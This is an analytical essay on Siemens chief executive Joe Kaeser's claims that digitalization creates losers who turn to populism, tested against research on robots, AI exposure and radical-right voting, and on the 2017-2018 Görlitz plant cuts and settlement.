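# Joe Kaeser on the winners and losers of digitalization and on social cohesion

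## 2016: Kaeser first describes who loses from digitalization

Joe Kaeser is a German manager who ran Siemens, the Munich-based engineering group, from August 2013 until 2021. Born in 1957 in Arnbruck, Lower Bavaria, he studied business administration in Regensburg and joined Siemens in 1980, working on the financial side of its components and semiconductor businesses. That work took him to Malaysia and, for the second half of the 1990s, to California. His Siemens Energy curriculum vitae (2026) lists him as chief strategy officer from 2004 and chief financial officer from 2006. As chief executive, he split Siemens into three listed companies, Siemens, the medical-technology maker Siemens Healthineers and the power-equipment maker Siemens Energy. The World Economic Forum's biography of him credits the split with creating significant value. Tobias Bäumler, chair of the central works council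 representing Siemens employees, sharply attacked the split in August 2026, according to *Siemens-Betriebsrat kritisiert Kaeser-Umbau* (2026). Kaeser now chairs the supervisory boards (the bodies that appoint and oversee a German company's managers) of Siemens Energy and Daimler Truck, and sits on the board of the gas company Linde. Daimler Truck's *Shareholders elect proposed Supervisory Board members and approve dividend of 1.90 euros* (2026) records his re-election there in May 2026.

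Outside the boardroom, Kaeser has become known for arguing that digitalization divides people into winners and losers, that populism and unrest follow if nobody looks after the losers, and that companies share the duty to prevent this. He developed the argument over several years. Most of what he says about who loses, and why, goes back to an interview in November 2015 and two appearances in the autumn of 2016.

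Digitalization here means the spread of software, networks, automation and AI through business and daily life. Industrie 4.0 is the German name for the digitalization of factories, which links machines, products and software models. Engineers build and test software copies of the product and the production line, which Siemens calls a digital twin, before they set up the real line. Data from the machines are then used to improve the model. In strategy+business' *Siemens CEO Joe Kaeser on the Next Industrial Revolution* (2016), the published version of the 2015 interview, Kaeser said that such a plant can make a single customized item at about the same unit cost as items made in a large batch.

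The social market economy is Germany's post-war model, which combines free markets with social protection and a fair spread of prosperity. Shareholder value is the view that a company should be judged by what it earns for its owners, and stakeholder value is the view that it should be judged by what it does for everyone it affects, including workers and society. Kaeser leans towards stakeholder value. Under him, Siemens used the phrase "business to society", which he explained in a brochure (Siemens, 2016) as a duty to contribute to the well-being and progress of society, with future generations in mind. But he sought returns for the owners, too. At the annual press conference of 10 November 2016, Kaeser and Thomas (2016), in *Twice-Raised Guidance Exceeded*, announced a proposed dividend of €3.60 a share, three percent more than the year before. They also put €100 million into a profit-sharing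 pool for employees below management. The pool then held €300 million and could pay out only once it reached €400 million.

### The Hamburg speech and the middleman

On 18 October 2016 Kaeser addressed the Übersee-Club, a Hamburg society that hosts lectures on business and politics. In *Führen im digitalen Zeitalter* ("Leading in the Digital Age"), Kaeser (2016) asked whether German companies could adapt to the changes ahead. He thought survival would depend on how well companies adapted, not on their size or speed. He compared fast companies to fast boats, which often have no clear course and only run aground sooner.

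In Kaeser's account, the others disappear because the internet lets the firms and people at either end of a value chain find each other and deal directly. A value chain is the series of firms a product passes through on its way to the customer, each of which is supposed to add something. Anyone in between now has to show what they contribute, and a firm that contributes nothing drops out. Kaeser put this in English as "The Internet cuts out the middleman". He called the result digital Darwinism, in which the weakest link is eliminated without mercy.

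He illustrated this with online shops such as Amazon and Zalando, the move from records and cassettes to streaming, and Airbnb, which at the time offered more than 300 private lodgings in Hamburg at an average of €57 a night. These examples show old firms losing ground better than they show middlemen vanishing. Amazon stands between manufacturer and buyer, as department stores did, and Airbnb stands between host and guest. In these trades, the internet replaced many local intermediaries with a few very large ones, which matters for who wins. Kaeser came close to this point when he said that scale is the key to success in the digital world and that the big players are in Silicon Valley, but he treated it as a problem of European competitiveness.

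To show how quickly companies become winners or losers, Kaeser cited the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American listed companies. He said that companies stayed in the index for an average of 60 years in the 1960s and about 16 by 2016, and that at this pace three quarters of the members would be gone by 2027. The figures suggest more turnover among large companies, but they are weaker evidence of failure. A company also leaves the index when a rival buys it, and a takeover can make its owners rich and leave most of its staff in their jobs.

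Kaeser's most important example came from Siemens itself. In 1980 the company introduced EWSD, a digital telephone exchange for public networks, and put the first one into service in Hamburg. Within a decade it led the world market. According to Kaeser, some young men from Silicon Valley visited the Siemens site in Munich's Hofmannstraße in the late 1980s, seeking investment in their start-up. They wanted to carry telephone calls over the internet. The Siemens people listened briefly and concluded that it would never work, and that if it could, they would have invented it themselves. The start-up was Cisco, which by 2016 had annual revenue of almost $50 billion. Siemens had to give up a business that had brought in more than a quarter of its revenue.

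Kaeser called the story true, but its details may be unreliable. He presented the dialogue as something handed down inside the company. In the strategy+business interview, he recalled that only a few companies in Silicon Valley were talking about internet applications and voice over the internet in 1994 and 1995, so a sales pitch for the technology in the late 1980s seems early. He also said that the exchange business had employed hundreds of thousands of people. Taken literally, that is at least 200,000, more than half of the 351,000 who worked for all of Siemens in 2016. He may have counted everyone who had depended on the business over the years, or rounded up for effect.

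Kaeser said that the collapse left its mark on the many people who lost their jobs, and that Siemens lost its good name in society because of it. But the lesson he drew was for managers, who should never be arrogant or too comfortable, or they will sleep through the next big change. The employers had misjudged a technology. As far as anyone knows, the workers who lost their jobs had not added too little value. Digital Darwinism, as he stated it, selects among firms, and employees who had no part in a firm's mistake then suffer for it.

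### Fewer people in the factory

Kaeser had already extended his argument from firms to workers in the November 2015 interview with strategy+business, eleven months before Hamburg, and he would do so more bluntly in later years. He said that data let a company shorten the chain from its supplier's supplier to its customer's customer. The links that add least disappear, so he argued that a company should cut out others before it is cut out itself. When the interviewer asked about jobs, he applied the same reasoning to labour. A shorter chain uses fewer resources, including people. Those who stay need different skills because they work beside machines that determine the next step faster than they do. He admitted that retraining them is "a lot of hassle".

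His only answer to the loss of jobs was growth. If automation makes a product much cheaper, more people can buy it, and the extra sales create work. He gave the example of cars. Of the world's seven billion people, perhaps four billion could drive and two billion could afford a car, and cheaper cars might bring in another 200 million buyers.

The number of jobs in an industry equals the quantity it produces multiplied by the labour each unit needs. If labour per car falls by a fifth, carmakers have to sell a quarter more cars to keep everyone employed. Kaeser's 200 million additional buyers would raise the market by ten percent, which would make up for a fall in labour per car of only about nine percent. In the same conversation he said that production of the Industrie 4.0 kind had increased productivity eightfold in five years. If he meant output per worker, sales would have to grow eightfold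 too. It would be unfair to hold him to offhand figures given over lunch, and the arithmetic covers only one industry. People who pay less for a car can spend more on other things, which creates work elsewhere. Still, the new jobs may arise in another trade or another country, and a machinist who has lost his job cannot simply move into them. Growth may well keep up the total number of jobs, but it does much less for the workers whose jobs disappear.

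Siemens's own figures for 2016 also show that a growing company can cut jobs. Kaeser and his finance chief reported one of the strongest years in the company's history, with net income of €5.6 billion and a workforce that had grown by more than 3,000. Over 35,000 people had joined, so about 32,000 must have left through retirement, resignation, the sale of a business or redundancy. In the final quarter, job cuts and similar measures cost nearly €200 million at the division that makes drives and equipment for process industries.

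Kaeser saw a political limit to digitalization as early as 2015. He described a debate with Andrew McAfee, co-author of *The Second Machine Age*, which argues that new technology will sharply reduce the need for labour. Kaeser had asked him whether most people would accept that the few cleverest were going to conquer the world. McAfee saw no reason why they should not. Kaeser replied that in a democracy the majority decides, and the majority does not consist of the brightest and fastest. He expected unions and churches to tell business that it was cutting out social justice along with the middlemen. He thought companies that failed to bridge the "societal divide" would get nowhere with Industrie 4.0. He was predicting that they would need public consent, which gives them a selfish reason to care about the losers, apart from any moral one.

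### Fear, inclusion and the call for the state

Kaeser was optimistic for most of the Hamburg speech. He said manufacturing made up 21.3 percent of Germany's economic output and employed 7.5 million people, and that Germany knew more about manufacturing than anyone else. Callaway, an American maker of golf clubs, had used Siemens software to cut its development time from two or three years to 10 to 16 months. Siemens could clear 85 percent of the alarms from 10,000 wind turbines around the world without sending anybody to the site. He offered the turbines as proof that a manufacturer can sell guaranteed results instead of equipment, but they also show that some work no longer needs a technician on site.

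Near the end, Kaeser said the pace of digitalization and globalization frightens many people. They wonder whether anyone will still need them, whether an algorithm or a robot will do their work, or even whether artificial intelligence will one day steer human beings. In his view, politics, science, business and the media shared the task of taking these worries seriously and explaining the consequences as well as the opportunities. He said digitalization has to be inclusive and benefit every part of society. He described Europe as a frame of mind that takes its weaker and less secure members along, and leadership as carrying the values of the social market economy into a new age of company founders.

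Kaeser's demand is clear enough, but he offered little in the way of a plan to meet it. He mostly called for changes in attitude, such as more courage, quicker decisions and more patience with people who fail. The money he committed was for innovation, with €1 billion over five years going to next47, the Siemens unit that backs start-ups. A new wind-turbine plant in Cuxhaven was to create 1,000 to 1,500 jobs, but only for people who could get there and do the work.

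Between the passages on fear and inclusion, Kaeser also complained about people who rely on the state. He said that effort had to be rewarded again in Germany, and that people who work hard and create jobs should not have to defend themselves for earning a few euros more than "those who call for the state" and expect it to put things right. This complaint is compatible with his call for inclusion, since the social market economy has always promised both to reward effort and to protect the weak. But he gave no way of telling the frightened worker, whom society should take along, from the citizen who relies on the state. A technician from the lost exchange business who asked for public help, for example, would have belonged to both groups.

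Companies call on the state as well. Kaeser used the speech to ask for a single European digital market, so that software firms could reach 500 million people at once. Seven weeks later, Siemens (2016) urged Germany and the EU in a position paper to make their innovation and funding policy more agile and less complex, and to direct it more towards products for the market. These requests are not improper, but they make the complaint in Hamburg seem to be about who asks the state for help and what they ask for.

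### "A kind of basic income"

A month after Hamburg, at the Berlin economic summit of the Munich daily *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Kaeser did call on the state. IG Metall's *Archiv der Meldungen* (2016), a news page the metalworkers' union runs for Siemens staff, quotes him in German as saying that some people would fall by the wayside because they simply could not keep up with the speed of the world. He said a kind of basic income was therefore "completely unavoidable".

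A basic income is a regular payment from the state, and it is unconditional if everyone receives it without a test of need or a duty to work. When the newspaper reported on 20 November that Kaeser wanted a basic income, many readers assumed he meant an unconditional one. According to Basic Income News (2016), Siemens's press office corrected this on Twitter two days later, saying he thought the state must cushion those harmed by technical progress but did not demand that it do so unconditionally. On 23 November, IG Metall still described his remark as being about an unconditional basic income.

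His view of the losers is clearer from the reason he gave than from the remedy. In Hamburg every part of society was to profit, but in Berlin he assumed that some people would not. He blamed the pace of change, which employees don't set, rather than a lack of effort. The conditions are still compatible with his earlier complaint, since the state could require proof of need, or a willingness to work, before it pays.

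## 2017: the German election and the link from automation to populism

Germany elected a new parliament on 24 September 2017, ten months after Kaeser told his Berlin audience that some people would fall by the wayside. The AfD (Alternative for Germany), a nationalist party that opposes immigration, won 13 percent of the vote and its first seats in the Bundestag. In *Kommentar Joe Kaeser zu den Ergebnissen der Bundestagswahl*, a statement that Siemens published within a day, Kaeser (2017) called the result a defeat for Germany's elites. He included himself among them, writing that "we" had dismissed the AfD's voters as people on the fringes of society and had once again stood by and watched.

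Kaeser asked the next government to invest in digital technology, in schools and apprenticeships, and above all in further training for people already working. He wanted to combine Industrie 4.0 with a "Social Market Economy 2.0". In the English version of the statement, he says that all people should profit from the fourth industrial revolution (the Davos term for the current wave of digital technology). In the German version he says "möglichst alle", as many as possible, which is closer to what he had said in Berlin.

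The statement mentions technology in one paragraph and the AfD in the next, without saying that one led to the other. Kaeser made the connection the following day in an interview with Reuters in New York. According to Scott (2017), in *Siemens CEO says globalism is the best response to German election*, Kaeser expected millions of people to lose their jobs as companies made more use of the internet, even though new jobs would appear. Older workers without the right skills would suffer most, while young workers "will be fine". People who were losing out increasingly opposed immigrants, and he took the election as a warning. His argument is that technology displaces older workers who cannot do the new jobs, and that some of them turn against immigrants and vote for a nationalist party. Part of this argument comes from the reporter's paraphrase, so Kaeser may have put it more loosely.

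His remedies were retraining for "those millions" and more openness. He said Germany owed its wealth to other nations' willingness to trade with it, and that its wealth and history gave it a duty towards refugees. Reuters noted that he made no specific recommendations beyond going out more and explaining things better. Openness also suited Siemens, which earned 87 percent of its revenue outside Germany, according to a May report by Zhong (2017), *Full of passion for a free global economy*. Two months after the election he was defending job cuts at Siemens, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Energiewende right in principle but badly managed* (2017).

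### Robots and factory jobs

Ten days before the election, four German economists had finished *German Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2017), a paper on the first step of this argument. It estimated that each industrial robot had destroyed two manufacturing jobs in Germany between 1994 and 2014, roughly 275,000 in total, and that new service jobs had fully made up for the losses. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) lowered the estimate to 1.7 jobs per robot and again found no effect on total employment.

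The researchers had robot data for each industry but not for each place, so they estimated how many robots each of 402 German districts had received. For every industry, they took the number of robots added nationally per worker and weighted it by the share of the district's workers in that industry. Wolfsburg, where Volkswagen builds cars, scores very high. A booming German industry might buy robots and hire people at the same time, which would make it hard to separate the effect of the robots from that of the boom. To address this, they used robot adoption in seven other European countries to predict the German figures.

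Over the twenty years, manufacturing employment fell by about 0.47 percent for each additional robot per thousand workers. The average district gained 4.6 robots per thousand workers, which implies a loss of about two percent of factory jobs. Factory employment in the average district fell by almost ten percent over the same period, so robots explain a modest part of the decline. The estimate is also imprecise, and it is not statistically significant at conventional levels under the stricter of the economists' two methods for calculating the margin of error.

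So Kaeser's first step holds for factories, and his remark that new jobs would appear also holds. His "millions" is harder to judge because he did not say where or by when. Weber (2023), in *Digitalisierung und Regulierung am Arbeitsmarkt*, describes a German simulation from 2016 in which digitalization removes 1.5 million jobs by 2025 and creates 1.5 million others. Compared with a scenario with less digitalization, demand for skilled workers with ordinary vocational training falls by about 770,000, while demand for more complex work rises by about 800,000. On those assumptions, millions of people across the industrial world would have to change jobs, but millions would not necessarily be out of work. Industrial robots are also an older and narrower technology than the networked machines Kaeser had in mind, so their record bears on his claim only by analogy.

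### Will the young be fine?

In German factories, robots reduced young people's job opportunities more than Kaeser supposed. Dauth and colleagues divided the loss of manufacturing jobs by what people were doing in 1994. A little over half came from people who had not yet started work that year and later found fewer openings in manufacturing. Only about a sixth came from people who already worked in manufacturing. They found fewer jobs at other factories, but they became more likely to stay with their employer, which offset most of that loss. Three quarters of the extra employment at their original plant was in occupations new to them, which generally paid better and involved less routine work.

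The effect on staying was twice as large in districts with above-average union membership. The economists suggest that German employers find dismissals costly and that strong works councils, which employees elect to influence such decisions, push them to find other work for their staff. One of the four, Südekum (2018), wrote in *Digitalisierung und die Zukunft der Arbeit* that robots had not led to layoffs and that companies had instead created fewer jobs for beginners.

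The beginners did not necessarily end up worse off. Many found work in the growing service sector, and in districts with more robots the young turned from apprenticeships towards university. Dauth and colleagues think the overall effect on them could even be positive. Müller, an economist at the Halle Institute for Economic Research, and his co-authors also give Kaeser some support, concluding that robots displace workers of all ages alike, while the new jobs that follow benefit the young most. This evidence suggests that young people lost a well-known way into a secure factory job but were better placed than older workers to find other work.

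The German figures are less informative about the oldest workers, the group Kaeser worried about. Someone who was 50 in 1994 had normally retired by 2014 and so drops out of the comparison. When the economists followed individual careers, they included only people aged 22 to 44 at the start. Those who had to leave their original plant lost earnings and did not easily recover. Dauth and colleagues also mention a 2019 study by Bessen and others, who found that older workers in particular tend to leave firms that invest in automation. Kaeser may well have been right that a machinist who loses his job at 55 is in more trouble than one who loses it at 25, but he overlooked the young people whom the factory never hires.

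AI gives more reason to doubt that the young will be fine. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Respondents aged 41 or younger saw a substantially higher risk of AI replacing them than older ones did. Jacobs connects this with 2025 research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which suggests that entry-level workers may be the most exposed to automation by AI. He adds that the young may just know more about AI or be more anxious. The survey measured fears, so it cannot show whether firms are hiring fewer young people. German factories responded to robots by hiring fewer beginners instead of dismissing staff, and young people adapted partly by going to university instead of taking apprenticeships. But Weber expects AI to affect highly qualified work much more than earlier technologies did. If firms respond to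 AI as the factories did to robots, graduates will have no obvious alternative of this kind.

### From the factory to the ballot box

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, economists and political scientists at Bocconi University in Milan, have produced the most direct evidence that automation changes votes. For *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), they studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A voter's current job is a poor measure of exposure to automation, because a robot may already have pushed that voter out of a better one. They therefore estimated which occupations each person would probably have held before robots spread, given that person's characteristics and region. They combined these estimates with a score for how easily machines can do the work of each occupation and with the pace of robot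 adoption in the country.

According to a summary by Bocconi University, a person at the 75th percentile of exposure is 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than one at the 25th, a large effect in a sample where such parties average around five percent. More exposed people are also less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with democracy. Some turn to the radical left instead, but PRI's *Italian job part II* (2022) estimates that this effect is only a third as large.

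This supports Kaeser's link from automation to populism better than his claim that the link runs through hostility to immigrants. Anelli and colleagues took account of voters' hostility to immigration and still found the effect. If automation worked only by turning people against immigrants, the effect should have disappeared. They did find that automation and such attitudes interact, so the route Kaeser describes may be one of several.

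*How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* tests that route more directly. The paper uses surveys from 26 European countries and measures an occupation's exposure to AI by how much its tasks overlap with what AI patents describe. People in more exposed occupations are more likely to support the radical right, and the analysis attributes this to their blaming migration for the effects of technology and losing trust in politics. The first explanation is almost exactly what Kaeser described. But such an analysis cannot show whether the blame or the party preference came first, and the surveys largely predate today's chatbots.

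The study that should trouble Kaeser most is about people who keep their jobs. In *The Declining Middle*, Kurer (2020) followed workers in routine jobs in Germany, Switzerland and Britain over several years and compared the political changes among those who left that work and those who stayed. Right-wing populists gained from people who felt they were slipping down the social order. Unemployment and acute hardship did not have this effect, and people who lost their jobs tended to respond with economic demands. In a 2017 version of the paper, Kurer reported that support for these parties faded once people left routine work, whether they moved up or down.

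Kurer's account fits Germany, where robots led to few dismissals. Many Germans stayed in occupations that fewer young people were entering, and could see that their kind of work was declining. The account fits less well with the finding that workers who stayed often moved into better jobs, though a promotion in a shrinking industry may not feel like progress. It also helps explain votes for the AfD, which are puzzling in Kaeser's version. People who mainly wanted compensation for a lost job would have little reason to choose the AfD because, as the economist Marcel Fratzscher told DW, no other party in the Bundestag wants deeper cuts to social benefits.

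Jacobs found something similar for AI. In his survey, workers who valued their job mainly for its pay started with the most negative view of AI's political effects. But when people expected AI to harm jobs in their own industry, political pessimism rose most among those who valued work for its purpose, company or status. They were also the quickest to conclude that the political system was rigged. Jacobs measured attitudes, which may not turn into votes for any particular party.

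Not all workers exposed to AI see themselves as losers. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of western Europe, notes that highly exposed workers tend to expect better pay and prospects, and argues that exposure is more likely to weaken support for redistribution than to strengthen it. Germans were divided in the University of Exeter's *Research shows social divides in how Germans use and perceive Generative AI*: 26 percent saw generative AI as a threat to their own job security, 36 percent as an opportunity and 37 percent as both. There is now solid evidence linking robots to support for the radical right, but whether AI has a similar effect is still an open question.

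### Refugees, culture and the AfD

Fox Business' *Nationalist Gains in German Election a Defeat for German Elites*, published the day after the September 2017 vote, gave a simpler explanation for the result: anger over Chancellor Angela Merkel's refugee policies. The timing favours this view. The number of robots per worker in Germany almost quadrupled between 1994 and 2014, but no nationalist party entered parliament in that period. The AfD did so in 2017, two years after hundreds of thousands of refugees arrived. Gradual automation cannot by itself explain a sudden jump in votes, although it may have made some voters more receptive to the party.

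The cultural and economic explanations may also apply to different people. *Income change and sympathy for right‐wing populist parties in the Netherlands* cites work by Halikiopoulou and Vlandas, who distinguish a core of supporters, moved mainly by nativism and cultural grievances, from a larger and less committed group with economic worries. Each member of the second group is less likely to vote for such parties, but the group is so large that it makes up more of their voters. Kaeser's argument could apply only to this second group. Anelli and colleagues told PsyPost, in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, that they had documented one process within an "inherently multi-causal phenomenon".

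Some AfD voters feared losing their jobs because of climate policy rather than technology. *The Green Transition and Political Polarization Along Occupational Lines* (Heddesheimer, Hilbig and Voeten, 2025) compares German counties before and after 2016, when the AfD began campaigning as the only party against policies to cut carbon emissions. Its support then rose more in counties where more people worked in polluting occupations. This fits Kaeser's broader view that people who expect to lose their livelihood will turn to a party that takes their side, but the AfD had to present itself as the defender of those jobs before it could gain from the fear. No German party opposes automation in the same way, so workers who fear it have to vote against someone or something else.

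### What better explanation could do

Kaeser's wish to explain things better makes most sense where people blame the wrong cause. If a worker blames immigrants for a job lost to software, a clear explanation might weaken the case for the AfD. But the worker would have to believe the person giving it, which makes the head of a company that sells factory automation an awkward choice. The study of AI exposure also found falling political trust alongside the misplaced blame.

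Kaeser proposed to explain why openness is good for Germany, but accepting that explanation would not improve the prospects of a worker in a declining trade. According to Bocconi University's summary, Colantone says that globalization and automation increase growth but also create winners and losers. The losers' grievance therefore does not come from a misunderstanding. Kaeser's admission that the elites had dismissed AfD voters addresses the problem more directly. If people turn to populists because they feel they have lost their standing, respect from the powerful would be part of the remedy, and listening would help more than explaining.

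Money alone may not be enough either. A fifth of the workers in Jacobs's survey would refuse to leave their job even for a guaranteed income of 120 percent of their pay, and Kurer suggests that traditional welfare policy may do little against right-wing populism. Südekum rejects an unconditional basic income, arguing that work is not running out and that many people want to earn their living. He would rather see wages that keep pace with productivity, more training, and employees who own a share of the firms that use the robots. Of these, Kaeser asked only for training. He did not mention a basic income in the statement or, as far as Reuters reported, in the interview, although he had called one unavoidable the year before.

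It is also his best-supported remedy, since German factories kept many of their workers by moving them to new tasks. Helping people whose employer has no other work for them is harder. Weber points out that someone with a family and 20 years in a job will not start a second apprenticeship on a few hundred euros a month. He proposes a state grant large enough to meet the needs of people in mid-career.

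## 2017 and 2018: Siemens cuts jobs in Görlitz

Six weeks after he called the election a defeat for the elites, Kaeser presented Siemens's annual results. In *Ziele erreicht*, their speech of 9 November, Kaeser, Kugel and Thomas (2017) called the year another outstanding one. Net income had risen to €6.2 billion. A week later Siemens announced that it would cut about 6,900 jobs over several years, close to two percent of its workforce. About half of the jobs were in Germany. Siemens planned to close two plants in the eastern state of Saxony, one in Görlitz, on the Polish border, with about 720 jobs, and one in Leipzig with about 200.

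### Too many turbines

Siemens made these cuts because demand had weakened, not directly because of automation. Siemens (2017) explained that world demand for large gas turbines had fallen drastically and would level out at about 110 a year, while manufacturers could build about 400. Renewable energy was putting pressure on other kinds of power generation. About 6,100 of the cuts were in the Power and Gas division, which builds equipment for power plants. Most of the others were in the business for large electric motors and generators, because customers in mining, steel and shipbuilding had stopped adding capacity.

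The workers in Görlitz were therefore losing out more to a change in energy supply than to digitalization. Kaeser's argument still largely applies to them. If companies owe something to people whose skills lose their value, it makes little difference whether automation or wind power caused the loss.

The figures for gas turbines don't explain why Siemens chose Görlitz. The plant has made industrial steam turbines since 1906, according to *Siemens Energy Görlitz*, a profile by the regional industry network Energy Saxony. These turbines drive generators, pumps and compressors, and customers use them in biomass plants, waste incinerators, district heating and ordinary power stations. In its announcement, Siemens gave no estimate of demand for them but said it wanted to concentrate production where costs were competitive. It later referred to a "cost gap" at Görlitz. Part of the problem was therefore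 the plant's high costs, and a company has more choice about how to deal with those than about the world market for power stations.

### The quarrel with Martin Schulz

Saxony's premier and economy minister immediately called the closures irresponsible in the Sächsische Staatsregierung's *Ministerpräsident Stanislaw Tillich und Wirtschaftsminister Martin Dulig zur heutigen Verlautbarung von Siemens* (2017). On 23 November, employees drove through Berlin in a convoy of 175 cars to a rally where IG Metall counted 2,500 people. The regional news site stol.it reported that some asked on their placards what would become of the people. Jürgen Kerner of IG Metall told the protesters that a group with a profit of €6.3 billion had a duty to spend some of it on its employees.

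Martin Schulz, leader of the centre-left Social Democrats (SPD), also spoke, saying that Siemens was throwing people out to make a little more profit. He called this "asozial" (antisocial). He had already suggested that the government could order less from Siemens in response, which might have put other Siemens jobs at risk.

Kaeser replied the same day with an open letter to Schulz in the business daily *Handelsblatt*. According to Reuters' *German SPD leader spars with Siemens CEO over job cuts* (2017), he warned that Schulz's "populist and aggressive slogans" could help Siemens's competitors, and pointed to €20 billion the company paid in taxes and social security contributions. He also questioned Schulz's own sense of responsibility, at a time when talks on a new federal government had just collapsed and Schulz had been refusing to join another coalition. *German SPD leader Martin Schulz*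 (2017), from WSWS, a socialist website hostile to both men, quotes Kaeser asking Schulz to consider "who is acting irresponsibly", those who tackle foreseeable problems early or those who avoid responsibility and dialogue.

Much of the letter was about energy policy. Kaeser thought Germany's move to renewable energy was right in principle but badly managed. According to Clean Energy Wire's summary, he complained that generous subsidies had created jobs mainly in China's solar industry, and that the government's refusal to cover the risks of coal and nuclear projects had put Siemens at a disadvantage in export markets. He was blaming the state for doing too little to help Siemens sell power plants, although in Hamburg he had complained about people who call for the state.

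Schulz repeated his charge the next day, saying that a company that makes such profits and then fires 6,900 people acts antisocially. The profits show that Siemens could afford to treat its workers well, but not that anyone wanted more turbines. Earning money from medical scanners is no obvious reason to keep building equipment the company cannot sell. But Kaeser's case for reducing capacity did not settle who should bear the burden, or why so much of it should fall on Görlitz.

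Lothar de Maizière, the last prime minister of East Germany and a Christian Democrat, made the criticism that came closest to Kaeser's own views. He accused Siemens of caring only about "despicable profits" and warned that frustration leads to extremism and drives more people out of the region. He said nobody should be surprised that the AfD was doing so well in the east. The party had already come first in Saxony in September, before Siemens announced any cuts, so the cuts could only have influenced later votes.

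Research on voting partly supports his warning. Kurer argues that populists profit more from a sense of lost standing than from unemployment. If so, the AfD might gain less from the 720 people at the plant than from neighbours who took its closure as a sign of the town's decline. Heddesheimer and colleagues found that the AfD gained votes in polluting counties, which suggests that the energy transition can have political effects of this kind, although a turbine factory is not necessarily a polluting workplace.

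### The works councils use Kaeser's argument

On 13 December the chairs of about 90 Siemens works councils, including the one in Görlitz, asked the founder's family to help stop the closures. Their letter, IG Metall's *Offener Brief an die Siemens-Familie* (2017), was addressed to Nathalie von Siemens. The chairs wrote that Kaeser "philosophizes" in public about unconditional basic incomes and the failure of elites but forgets his much-quoted responsibility when it comes to his own employees. They said the company was sacrificing workers, without economic need, to anonymous shareholders and excessive profit targets. They asked whether this was what the social market economy now looked like, and warned that such behaviour helps extreme forces and deepens the divide in society.

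Two of these points are unfair or at least too simple. Kaeser had not asked for an unconditional basic income, as his press office had explained a year earlier. The economic need was real in the large gas turbine business, even if the group as a whole was thriving.

But the comparison with his statement on the election is hard to rebut. If Kaeser believed what he had written about the failure of the elites, he had to weigh the political damage in Görlitz when deciding whether to close the plant, even though that damage would never appear in Siemens's accounts. The works councils did not need to prove that closing a factory produces AfD voters, since Kaeser had already accepted the general point.

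Kaeser could reply that a company can cut jobs without abandoning people if it helps them find other work. The works councils complained partly that Siemens had not started by offering such help. They accused it of letting news about threatened plants come out bit by bit in the press, and of threatening compulsory redundancies despite existing agreements, while their own representatives were offering to discuss alternatives.

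### Would new jobs elsewhere help Görlitz?

Kaeser became more conciliatory within days. On 20 December he met Michael Kretschmer, Saxony's new premier, in Munich. In their joint statement, Siemens (2017) promised to examine all options that could offer prospects to "the people and the entire region". One option was a future fund to help shape the digital transformation.

He went further at a reception Die Zeit held in Davos on 24 January 2018. "We are not going to let Görlitz down," he said, according to the newspaper's own account, *Siemens CEO at ZEIT Reception Davos* (2018). He said the fourth industrial revolution would eliminate 3,000 jobs at Siemens in the next two to five years, but that the company would create about 15,000 in the same period. He thought it would be natural to talk about retraining the 3,000. He denied having had a fight with Schulz and said Schulz had perhaps been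 relying on "alternative facts".

Kaeser gave two explanations for the cuts that evening. He blamed the fourth industrial revolution, but he also said that he had to act if he had no orders and renewables were pushing back fossil power. Siemens had given the second explanation in November. The first made Görlitz an example of his favourite theme. It also made the problem look like one that called for retraining, which he usually recommended for people who lose out to digitalization.

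In his letter to Schulz, Kaeser had said that Siemens would hire around 16,000 people in Germany if it kept up its recent pace of 5,200 a year. The 15,000 jobs he mentioned in Davos are so close to that figure that he was probably counting the same hires. But many new employees replace others who retire or resign. In the year in which Siemens hired 5,200 people in Germany, its German workforce grew by only about 2,000, from 113,000 to 115,000. At that rate it would gain some 6,000 jobs in three years, much less than five new jobs for every one lost.

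Even 15,000 additional jobs would not have helped Görlitz much if they were in Munich or Erlangen. Siemens said in November that it had 3,200 vacancies and wanted to move as many of the affected employees as possible into them, with training where necessary. The offer might suit an engineer without ties better than someone with a house, a working partner and elderly parents in Görlitz. If people accepted, the town would lose them as well as the factory, and de Maizière had warned about this kind of migration.

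The German evidence on robots does not prove Kaeser right either. The factory workers Dauth and colleagues studied could often move to new tasks at the same plant, but workers cannot do that if the plant closes. New jobs elsewhere can offset job losses in the national statistics, but Görlitz needed Siemens to keep work there or bring in new work.

The day after his promise, Kaeser sat next to Donald Trump at a dinner for business leaders in Davos. According to the White House transcript, he congratulated the president on his tax reform and announced that Siemens would develop its next generation of gas turbines in Charlotte, in the United States. This was awkward to say while telling German turbine workers that there were no orders, although Görlitz did not make gas turbines and so was not losing this work to Charlotte. Siemens was also planning to cut 1,800 American jobs. IG Metall noted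 that the remark had further damaged Kaeser's reputation, and that even shareholders had criticized the company at their annual meeting that January.

### What the union and the works council won

Siemens, IG Metall and the central works council reached a framework agreement on the night of 7 to 8 May 2018. Siemens' *Eckpunkte zur Restrukturierung und Zukunftspakt zur Gestaltung des Strukturwandels vereinbart* (2018) announced that the Görlitz site, which six months earlier the company had planned to close, would become the world headquarters for industrial steam turbines.

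The final agreement followed on 24 September. Siemens now planned to cut about 2,900 jobs in Germany instead of 3,400, mainly because it was keeping Görlitz and some work at a generator factory in Berlin (Siemens, 2018). Görlitz would lose about 170 jobs, close to a quarter of the original 720. The other large cuts were in Berlin (700), Mülheim (600) and the offices in Erlangen and Offenbach (870 together). Siemens hoped to sell the Leipzig factory.

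Siemens still planned to save about €500 million worldwide in its power division. Despite the public anger, the protests and negotiations had saved only about one in seven of the German jobs at risk. They did more to improve the terms on which the other jobs would be cut. IG Metall (2018) reported that there would be no compulsory redundancies, that terms for partial retirement would improve, and that regional agencies would help with training and job security. The union also claimed that no sites would close, though Siemens said it would close its Offenbach site and keep the core activities in the surrounding region.

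Kaeser's promise may have helped Görlitz, but the employees were also in a strong position. Birgit Steinborn, who chaired the central works council, pointed out that an existing job security agreement ruled out closures and compulsory redundancies and would remain in force. Workers at a company without such an agreement would have depended much more on their chief executive's conscience.

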